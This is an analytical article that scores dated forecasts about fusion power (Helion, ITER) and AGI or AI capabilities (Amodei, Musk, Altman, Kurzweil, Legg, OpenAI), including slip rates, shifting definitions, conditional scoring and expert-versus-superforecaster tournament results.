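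Forecasts about a fusion machine can refer to several different achievements. Scientific break-even means the fusion reactions release more energy than went into the plasma. The National Ignition Facility, a US government laser laboratory, announced in December 2022 that it had passed this point. Net electricity is much harder, because the machine must generate more electricity than it consumes. "Electricity from fusion", Helion's present goal for its prototype, requires only that some of the recovered electricity came from fusion.

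| Said | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A reactor that breaks even, in three years | 2017 | Missed |
| Aug 2015 | Net energy gain within 24 months, a 50-megawatt pilot plant by 2019 | Aug 2017 and 2019 | Both missed |
| Jan 2016 | Net energy in a couple of years, commercial power in six | 2018 and 2022 | Both missed |
| Oct 2018 | Break-even in less than three years | Oct 2021 | Missed |
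| 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris, the seventh prototype, as soon as 2024 | 2024 | Missed, and the goal later dropped |
| May 2023 | Polaris shows that it can produce electricity in 2024 | End of 2024 | Missed |
| Jul 2025 | Polaris generates electricity later in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| May 2023 | A power plant online by 2028, reaching 50 megawatts after a year | End of 2028 and 2029 | Open |

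The 2014 forecast comes from an announcement by Y Combinator, the start-up investor, which reported that Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, said his company could build a break-even reactor in three years. Kirtley was more careful in the Wall Street Journal that year, saying "If our physics holds, we hope to reach that goal" in the next three years. SNS's *Helion* (2025) reprints that quotation in a Reddit user's list of old claims, which is also the source of the rows for 2015, 2016 and 2018. Those three are mostly reporters' summaries, so they are weaker evidence of what the company forecast.

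The forecasts put a power plant about four years away in 2015, six in 2016 and five in 2023. Between August 2015 and May 2023 the forecast date moved from 2019 to 2028, a slip rate of about 1.2 years per year. It has not moved since. Helion signed a contract with Microsoft in 2023 to supply power to its data centres, and GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* reports that Helion will owe financial penalties if it misses the 2028 deadline.

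Since the contract, Helion has kept the 2028 date but changed its description of the target. When it announced the deal, Helion (2023) aimed to "begin producing electricity by 2028". Helion (2025) said it was still "on track to deliver electricity from fusion to Microsoft by 2028". In February 2026, Kirtley said in *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026) that the company was "on schedule to still have first electrons to the grid in 2028", and that it was going to be hard. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that by September Helion had removed the forecast of electricity by 2028 from its website. Helion now says there that the plant will begin "initial operations in 2028", a phrase it does not define.

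Neuhauser also quotes Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, telling a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. The 2023 announcement already allowed a year for the plant to build up to 50 megawatts, which put full power in about 2029, so the forecast has slipped only slightly, to "2029 or 2030". Reporters had often shortened the original forecast to 50 megawatts by 2028, and a scorer who used their version would mark Helion down for a forecast it never made.

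The weaker wording about first electricity matters more. According to Siebens, the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether the plant must also supply any power. If the plant is connected in December 2028 and fires a few test pulses, Helion may be able to say it met its commitment, while anyone who took "producing electricity" literally in 2023 would call it a miss. The 2023 wording is the fair resolution criterion because investors and Microsoft's shareholders relied on it.

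Helion had already changed a target in this way with Polaris. In *Converting fusion energy into electricity*, on its website, Helion acknowledges that it spoke of "net electricity" in 2021 and says the term did not fit the prototype's commercial purpose and "wasn't as clear as we intended". Neuhauser points out that the term is common among fusion developers and has a specific meaning. Helion made the change earlier than the recent reports suggest, since it already gave the goal as "electricity from fusion" in a 2023 slide presentation. It therefore lowered the target before the 2024 deadline and then missed the lower target too.

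The outlook for 2028 is poor. As of February, Helion had not started assembling the plant's reactor. It is also building a small test machine because earlier prototypes left open questions about how the plasma rings form and merge. John Slough, a co-founder who has since left, told Scientific American that firing the rings together so fast would cause a "catastrophic" loss of the magnetic field that holds them (*Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*). Kirtley replies that Slough relies on outdated models and that a pulse is too short for many instabilities to grow. Helion publishes little data, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The company has made physical progress, including a plasma temperature of 150 million degrees, a record for a private machine, but none of its forecasts was about temperature.

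Helion's private rivals mostly name later dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has raised more money than Helion, plans to switch on a test reactor in 2027 and a power plant in the early 2030s. Fundraising may have influenced Helion's dates, since the company has raised $1.5 billion while promising to be first.

### ITER

ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, is owned by governments, including those of the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. It has no shares to sell and no customers. It is meant to produce about ten times as much fusion energy as is used to heat the plasma, but it will not generate electricity. Each official schedule has included a date for the first plasma, when the machine is switched on. Later schedules have also included a date for running on deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen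 that fuse most easily.

| Schedule | First plasma | Deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The date for first plasma slipped 18 years over 18 years, a slip rate of 1. The deuterium and tritium date slipped 12 years over 14, a rate of 0.86. The project has already missed three dates for first plasma. Dates can therefore slip even without a chief executive who has stock to promote, though governments also had reasons to prefer an early date when they approved the money.

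ITER's latest delay partly reflects a change of plan. Under the 2016 schedule, first plasma was to be a brief, low-power test of an incomplete machine. The 2024 schedule replaces it with the start of research on a much more complete one, so the nine-year delay overstates how much later the science will begin. The milestone for operating with deuterium and tritium, whose definition did not change, slipped only four years in the eight years between the schedules. ITER made its first milestone more demanding as the date slipped, while Helion made its milestones easier, so comparing the two by dates alone would be unfair to ITER.

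### Forecasts that depended on funding

Fusion researchers respond that the old dates assumed more funding than the field received. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs the fusion start-up Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that optimism about fusion being a few years away "implies that there would be adequate and sustained funding". He says governments never provided enough, and many researchers moved to other fields during the lean years and did not come back.

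The best support for this reply is a 1976 plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which set out five levels of spending. It projected a demonstration plant in 1990 at the highest level and in 1993, 1998 and 2005 at the next three. At the lowest level, it projected that no plant would ever be built. Actual spending stayed below the four levels that came with dates, so only the forecast of no plant applied.

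This was a proper conditional forecast because it stated the amounts of money beforehand, which most forecasts didn't. None of the 45 sentences that Takeda and colleagues extracted mentions a budget, though the surrounding pages may. A scorer should treat a date given without a condition as an unconditional forecast, because otherwise the speaker could excuse any miss by saying the date depended on funding.

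A forecast with a stated condition can be scored like a bet that is called off if the condition fails. Suppose a researcher says that, with a certain budget, a plant has a probability p of running by 2040. If the budget doesn't arrive, there is no score. If it does, she gets the usual Brier penalty. Let q be her real probability that the budget arrives, and r her real probability of a plant by 2040 if it does. Her expected penalty is

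q × [r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²]

The factor q only scales the penalty, so the penalty is still lowest at p = r, and she still does best by reporting honestly. This isn't true if she can influence whether the money comes.

The called-off bet scores only r, but the public usually hears the date without the condition. Suppose r is 60%, the chance q of the budget is 20%, and the chance of a plant without the budget is 5%. The overall probability of a plant is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%. A researcher who tells a newspaper "60% by 2040, given proper funding" may be honest and still leave readers expecting something nearly four times as likely as she believes. The solution is to ask for q as well and score it separately. With the log score, the two scores add up to the score for the joint forecast that the money comes and the plant follows, since ln(qr) = ln q + ln r. Forecasters who were right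 about the physics but wrong about politicians then get credit for the first and a penalty for the second.

It also helps to publish how many of a person's forecasts were called off. Otherwise someone could attach an unlikely condition to every forecast and almost never be scored.

Some conditions, such as Kirtley's "if our physics holds," can't be checked separately from the outcome. When the reactor didn't work, he could say that the physics hadn't held. A forecast with that condition can hardly fail, so a scorer should ignore the condition or leave the forecast out.

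Lack of funding is a much weaker explanation for missed dates among private companies today. Total reported investment has grown from $1.9 billion in 2021 to $14.24 billion in 2026, yet the decade in which the industry expects fusion power has not moved closer. Helion announced its 2024 date for net electricity together with a $500 million funding round and still missed it. In 2026, two-thirds of companies surveyed still named funding as a main short-term challenge, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The typical firm needed about $700 million more in 2025 to build its first plant, according to the Fusion Industry Association. If a company gave a date along with the amount it needed, outsiders could score the forecast, since they can usually see whether the company has raised the money.

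## Dated statements about AGI and AI capabilities

AGI has no agreed test, whereas a fusion forecast can be checked by whether a plant supplies electricity to a grid. Each forecaster has to define AGI, and several have changed their definition along with the date. A slip rate is meaningful only if both dates refer to the same target, so the tables below give the target beside each date.

### Amodei's dates for powerful AI

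Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, usually speaks of "powerful AI" instead of AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do on a computer, and runs in millions of copies. He summarizes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

| Said | Target | Forecast | Implied date |
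|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | A model that seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's talk | "two or three years" | Aug 2025 to Aug 2026 |
| Oct 2024 | Powerful AI | Could come "as early as 2026", or take much longer | None |
| Mar 2025 (Anthropic) | Powerful AI | Expected in "late 2026 or early 2027" | About Jan 2027 |
| Mar 2025 (Amodei) | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | "two years, three years, maybe four", at 70 to 80% confidence | Mar 2027 to Mar 2029 |
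| Jan 2026 | Powerful AI | Could be 1 to 2 years away | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 |
| Feb 2026 | Powerful AI | 1 to 3 years, as a 50/50 hunch | Feb 2027 to Feb 2029 |
| Jun 2026 | Powerful AI | Likely if AI's scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" | Jun 2027 to Jun 2028 |

Amodei gave the 2023 answer to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. The period it covered has ended, and it seems to have come true. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel told Amodei he had been right, but was unsatisfied because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. The 2023 answer set an easier target than the later forecasts, so putting them in one series would wrongly suggest that Amodei has moved his AGI forecast from early 2026 to late 2027.

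The two statements from March 2025 cause a subtler problem, because whether Amodei has a rolling forecast depends on which one a scorer starts from. The company's date centers on about January 2027. Amodei's own range, in the *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), the transcript of a public conversation on 10 March, centers on March 2028. His latest range, from *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), centers on about December 2027. Measured from the company's date, the forecast moved eleven months later in fifteen months, a slip rate of 0.7, but measured from his own, it moved three months earlier, a slip rate of −0.2.

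His February 2026 numbers also allow for more delay. He gave a 50% chance of powerful AI within one to three years and 90% within ten. With a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance within three years, the chance within ten is 1 − 0.5^(10/3), or almost exactly 90%. Someone with those beliefs could honestly say "50% within three years" again in 2027 and 2028. A scorer could not call that evasive unless the forecaster had also claimed to know the date more precisely.

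The January and June statements are harder to score. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote only that powerful AI could be one to two years away. The June forecast depends on the scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve predictably with more computing power. Amodei has since begun to argue for slower progress, and in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (September 2026) he called the current pace a warning sign that "we need to slow down". If the industry slows down, he will have a good reason to name a later date, but he did not make his earlier dates conditional on the industry keeping its pace.

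### Musk's and Altman's dates

Musk has forecast AI that outdoes people since 2020, and Altman has dated AGI and superintelligence under several descriptions.

| Said | Target | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Jul 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | In less than five years | Mid-2025 |
| Musk, May 2022 | AGI | Would be surprised not to have it by 2029 | 2029 |
| Musk, Mar 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | Probably next year | End of 2025 |
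| Musk, Jun 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | Perhaps this year, otherwise "next year for sure" | End of 2026 |
| Musk, Jan 2026 | AI smarter than any human | Perhaps this year, next year at the latest | End of 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman, May 2023 | AI above expert level in most domains | Conceivable within ten years | 2033 |
| Altman, Sep 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible in "a few thousand days" | About 2033 |
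| Altman, Jan 2025 | AGI | Probably during Donald Trump's second term | Jan 2029 |
| Altman, Feb 2026 | Early versions of true superintelligence | Perhaps a couple of years away | Early 2028 |

Musk made the 2020 forecast to the New York Times, the next two on Twitter (now X), and the others at a start-up event and at the World Economic Forum in Davos. His dates have moved both earlier and later. His 2022 date was later than his 2020 forecast implied. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he moved his date four years earlier, and many others in the field made smaller shifts in the same direction. Between March 2024 and January 2026 he moved it later by one or two years, depending on which half of his January sentence is used, which gives a slip rate between 0.5 and 1.1.

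In June 2025 he set the end of 2026 as his outer limit with the words "for sure". In January 2026 he moved that limit to the end of 2027. The original deadline is still a few weeks away.

Musk's end-of-2025 forecast can reasonably be scored as wrong, because he forecast the same event again in January 2026, which he would not have done if he thought it had already happened. He never specified a test for "smarter than any single human", so someone could argue that the forecast came true in part, since models were beating nearly everyone at contest mathematics and programming by the end of 2025. But in February 2026 Patel was still hiring people for tasks that consist entirely of reading and writing text. He told Amodei that a model might do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking the best clips from a transcript, and that he could not coach it to improve as he would an employee.

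In 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues published a forecast that pointed to 2033 for superintelligence. The forecast he gave at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 pointed to early 2028, a slip rate of about −1.9. He deserves little credit for this so far, because he hedged each of these statements with "conceivable", "possible" or "may", and the 2026 forecast was for "early versions" of superintelligence, which is an easier target.

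Altman's January 2025 forecast of AGI, in a Bloomberg interview, is the exception, since "probably" implies more than 50%. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But by October 2025 Altman was describing AGI as a transition with no single starting point, according to TechRadar, and that December he said on a podcast that AGI had gone "whooshing by". Under this newer account, he could declare the forecast correct at any time. The charter is a fairer test because it was OpenAI's public definition of AGI when he made the forecast.

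### Forecasters who kept one date

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has predicted since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet on the prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that call for three judges and two-hour interviews. He kept the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), so his slip rate is 0 over 25 years. Betting at even odds also commits him to a probability above 50%, a commitment most executives avoid.

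Kurzweil's target resembles the one Amodei gave in 2023, a model that seems like an educated person for an hour. If Patel is right that such models already exist, Kurzweil's date of 2029 may prove too late. But nobody has yet run the test under the rules of the bet, and two hours with a judge who is trying to expose the machine is harder than an hour of ordinary conversation.

In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind (now part of Google), put a 10% chance on roughly human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In December 2025, on Google DeepMind's podcast, he still gave a 50% chance by 2028.

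Legg's unchanged date implies that he took new evidence into account. His three dates closely fit a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve stretched out to the right. Under that curve, fourteen years without AGI should have moved his median from 2028 to about 2035. By keeping 2028, he in effect judged that progress since 2011 had shortened the wait by about seven years. Part of that reduction may come from an easier target, because he now speaks of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

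| Forecaster | Target | Earlier date | Latest date | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Smarter than any single human | End of 2025 (said Mar 2024) | End of 2026 or 2027 (said Jan 2026) | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Jan 2027 or Mar 2028 (said Mar 2025) | Dec 2027 (said Jun 2026) | 0.7 or −0.2 |
| Altman | Superintelligence | 2033 (said May 2023) | Early 2028 (said Feb 2026) | −1.9 |
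| Kurzweil | Passing the Turing test | 2029 (said 1999) | 2029 (said 2024) | 0 |
| Legg | Human-level, later "minimal", AGI | 2028 (said 2011) | 2028 (said Dec 2025) | 0 |

### The claim that AI would write 90% of code

At the March 2025 event, Amodei also made a much shorter-term forecast about programming. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world where AI writes 90% of the code, and added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026.

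He did not say whose code he meant, but he was answering a question about jobs and went on to predict the same for every industry, so most listeners would have understood him to mean programming in general. On that reading the forecast missed by a wide margin, although nobody has measured AI's share of code across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. At Google, AI generated 50% of new code in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

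In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. The company's later figures make that doubtful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. If the share had already been 90% in September 2025, Anthropic would be unlikely to have described it as more than 80% eight months later. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt also thought the forecast had not come true. He estimated that AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, and a larger share of code such as single-use scripts, which Amodei may have been counting.

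The forecast has since come true at Anthropic, about a year after the deadline, so it counts as late fulfilment. In an amended filing for its planned share listing, the company disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If the share was still below 90% in May, the lead-time ratio is between 2.4 and 3.1, using the six-month end of Amodei's range. For programming in general, the event appears to be still pending, and the ratio is at least 3.5.

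A yes-or-no score rightly gives Amodei a miss on either reading. But he was much closer than a sceptic who said in March 2025 that Anthropic was five years away from this point. Anthropic took about a year and a half to reach it, so Amodei was wrong by one year and the sceptic by three and a half. If both dates were medians, Amodei forecast better. If both were dates by which the forecaster was 90% confident the event would happen, the pinball loss is 0.9 for Amodei and 0.35 for the sceptic, so the sceptic forecast better. The two tie at 78% confidence. "I think we'll be there" probably expresses less confidence than that, so Amodei scores better on the narrow reading. His score on that reading should still carry a penalty, because he offered it only after the deadline.

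Amodei is right that he never said companies would soon need 90% fewer programmers, though many people took the forecast that way. In the same answer, he explained that a programmer would still have to decide what to build and judge whether the design was secure. In 2026 he laid out a scale that begins with AI writing 90% of lines of code, which he called "a very weak criterion". The next steps are AI writing all the lines, then doing 90% of the work of today's software engineers, then doing all of it. The last step is a 90% fall in demand for engineers.

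Lines of code are a weak measure of output. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company wrote that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The filing gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. In February, Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months before.

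### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set the dates for its research intern and automated researcher in a livestream on 28 October 2025. It has not moved either date, so the slip rate is 0, but its description of the targets has changed.

| Described in | Research intern, by September 2026 | Automated researcher, by March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Has intern-level abilities and significantly speeds up human researchers | Fully autonomous, runs independent research projects |
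| Mar 2026 | Takes on tasks that would take a person a few days | Many agents that independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and other fields |
| Sep 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

The first row is based on The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, and the second on an interview in which chief scientist Pachocki described the plans to The Decoder. The third is based on *Research acceleration* (2026), the 6 September post in which OpenAI declared the intern goal met.

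The tasks are still a few days long, as in March. The September definition adds "well-defined" and "under human direction", but these words arguably only spell out what anyone expects of an intern. The addition of "including" matters more, because a system that finishes one few-day task in five would meet the new definition. Under the March version, a manager would delegate such tasks to the system and would want it to succeed most of the time. The 2028 goal has changed more than the intern goal. "Fully autonomous" has become "under human supervision", which OpenAI wants partly for safety reasons, and the research topics have narrowed to AI itself.

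OpenAI's best-known evidence is that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. This figure measures how long the AI agents ran. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that it amounts to 24.8 hours of agent time, with many agents running at once, for every eight hours a person works, and that it doesn't establish that research output has tripled. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in Fortune, mistakenly says the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each human day, which makes the goal look more thoroughly met than OpenAI claimed.

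The other measurements are closer to the goal. Between January and July, agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths, as judged by another AI system. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition, and longer ones presumably needed more help. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. Agents did very little high-level planning.

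On this evidence, OpenAI met the goal as it worded it in September, and did so on time. It is less clear whether it met the March version, because a system that needs correcting on most half-day tasks still counts as an intern, but a researcher can't leave it to work alone on a project for several days.

Altman said in the livestream that it was "plausible" OpenAI would reach both goals on time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Pachocki said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", though OpenAI was planning around them. Given these caveats, a fair scorer would not have counted missing the September goal as a failed prediction, and so can't count reaching it as a correct one. The scorer can still record that OpenAI reached a publicly dated goal, which Tesla and Helion mostly failed to do.

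### Anthropic's official date and Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, knew of no AI company other than Anthropic with an official date for AGI. He found that Anthropic had stated this date with varying confidence. In a summary of its March 2025 advice to the White House, the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the advice itself, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the summary cited, was even more tentative. Greenblatt decided to treat the forecast as a 50% chance.

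He then turned Amodei's description of powerful AI into three abilities that outsiders could look for. The AI would have to do AI research with almost no human help, at least as fast as people do it now. It would also have to do nearly all the remote scientific research of any single company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast is wrong. He chose July because a charitable reading of "early 2027" could extend to the middle of the year. The first ability is probably the easiest to check, because AI companies will automate their own research as soon as they can.

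Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance, mainly because of a trend found by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR tracks the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the trend continued, models would manage 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, far short of automating a company's engineering. He also expected models to do worse on messy real work than on METR's tests, and thought they could take a long time to gain the last few missing skills. He estimated that even engineers working ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since research also depends on experiments and computing power.

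He still expected a gap, perhaps of years, between automating engineering and powerful AI, but one counterargument made him less certain. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do independent software work, so a trend fitted to such a short history might not hold, and another eighteen months at that pace could be enough to close the gap.

He worked backwards from a March 2027 arrival and listed what the world should look like along the way, so he could check the forecast before 2027. Company reports now allow a rough comparison with his list.

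| Month | What Greenblatt expected if Anthropic's date were right | What the companies reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mar 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes day-long tasks | Anthropic's research staff guessed that AI multiplied their output by about 4, and the company thought the true figure somewhat lower |
| Jun 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks | Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks in May |
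| Sep 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months | OpenAI's agents completed some tasks of a few days, under human direction |
| Dec 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September |

The comparison is loose, because staff tend to overestimate their own output and no company published the exact quantities he listed. Still, progress has been faster than he expected. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the March row. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, a level his trend had predicted for the end of the year. He expected models to need another year or more to score close to full marks on SWE-bench, a test in which they fix real software bugs, but Anthropic reported in June that they already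 had. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company's pace of development was twice the previous year's, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered a drastic acceleration imminent.

Progress has probably still been too slow for Anthropic's date. Agents that need human help with half-day tasks are far from the September row, let alone the December one. Greenblatt said in advance that if the June conditions came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% and put his 50% date at the start of 2031. The evidence on the June row is mixed, so applying his rule today gives a probability between 6% and 15%. Amodei said in February that it was very clear nobody had a country of geniuses yet, and that "everyone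 in Washington would know it" if they did.

The window runs until mid-2027, and both forecasts are already specific enough to score. Anthropic's 50% gets a log score of −0.69 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Greenblatt's 6% gets −2.81 if it does and −0.06 if it doesn't. Anthropic has the better expected score only if the true chance was above 23%. A single miss at 50% would be weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement. Greenblatt mainly asked the company to admit any miss and change its views accordingly.

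### Shifting definitions and fast progress

Speakers have redefined their AI targets in different directions. Amodei moved from a convincing conversation partner to a Nobel-level workforce, which is much harder, while Legg's "minimal AGI" sets a lower bar than "human-level" may have suggested in 2011. OpenAI replaced AGI as its target with an AI researcher that works mostly on AI. A scorer who looks only at dates would conclude that Legg's and OpenAI's forecasts held steady while Amodei's slipped, although part of the difference comes from the changed targets.

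The changes are not always evasive, because most of these definitions bundle many abilities that people expected to arrive at about the same time but that haven't. Amodei's 2024 description of powerful AI said it would be able to "prove unsolved mathematical theorems, write extremely good novels, write difficult codebases from scratch". AI did the first of these in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. That part of Anthropic's forecast came true before the window opened. AI has not written extremely good novels, so a yes-or-no score for the whole bundle gives no credit for the theorems.

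Amodei had expected this unevenness. In February he told Patel he was almost certain that AI would be able to do tasks whose results can be checked, such as code, and a little less certain that it could plan a mission to Mars, write a novel or make a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Mathematics belongs in the same group as code because a computer can check a proof.

People who doubted Musk's robotaxi dates or Helion's power plant have so far been right. Sceptics of AI forecasts have a more mixed record. They have been right about several announced dates, but within the same year they have also underestimated how soon some abilities would arrive. Greenblatt is the clearest example because he put numbers on his expectations. He may well be right about July 2027, but the 16-hour tasks he forecast for December arrived about eight months early.

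## Whether insiders forecast better than outsiders

Public statements are a poor way to compare insiders with outsiders because executives choose which events to forecast and their critics choose which forecasts to attack. Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question about the same date, usually for a probability, including people who would never have raised the subject. However, few long-range questions have been resolved, and most of the AI questions with known answers were about events three years away or less.

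Tournaments also rarely separate out insiders in the strict sense. They compare domain experts, who work or do research in a field, with superforecasters, the name Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave to the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. A professor of machine learning is an expert on AI but may not know what Anthropic will release next year, so results for experts are only indirect evidence about insiders.

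### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of those 38 were about AI abilities.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
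|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every row. On the Olympiad, their log score is −3.8, against −2.5 for the experts. But the four misses probably provide little more evidence than one would, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed all four.

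The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

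In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on hydrogen. That weakens the case that the AI experts knew something the superforecasters didn't, because people who always expect their own field to speed up will look well informed whenever it does.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field had nearly identical accuracy. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, compared with a gap of 0.18 between the best and worst groups.

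The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has questioned more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters since 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI and careers, compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
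| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, and most panellists lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, and the average lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
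| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panellists 4% | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts were too low, even with a few weeks left in the year, because a record score can't fall. Revenue could still fall again before the year ends. A group's median also hides disagreement within the group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench problems by 2030, although the group's median was low.

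Industry employees on the panel probably forecast no better than outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic difference between the beliefs of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals, and people with similar beliefs will have made similar errors. Heads of AI companies were the exception, as they expected much more progress than the median expert. Todd judges that these leaders were "only a little" too optimistic about the past 18 months. His comparison favours them somewhat because they, unlike the panel, chose what to forecast.

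A third set of results comes from people who follow AI closely. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 of them through its newsletter and social media at the start of 2025. About three-quarters of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores their forecasts.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
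|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

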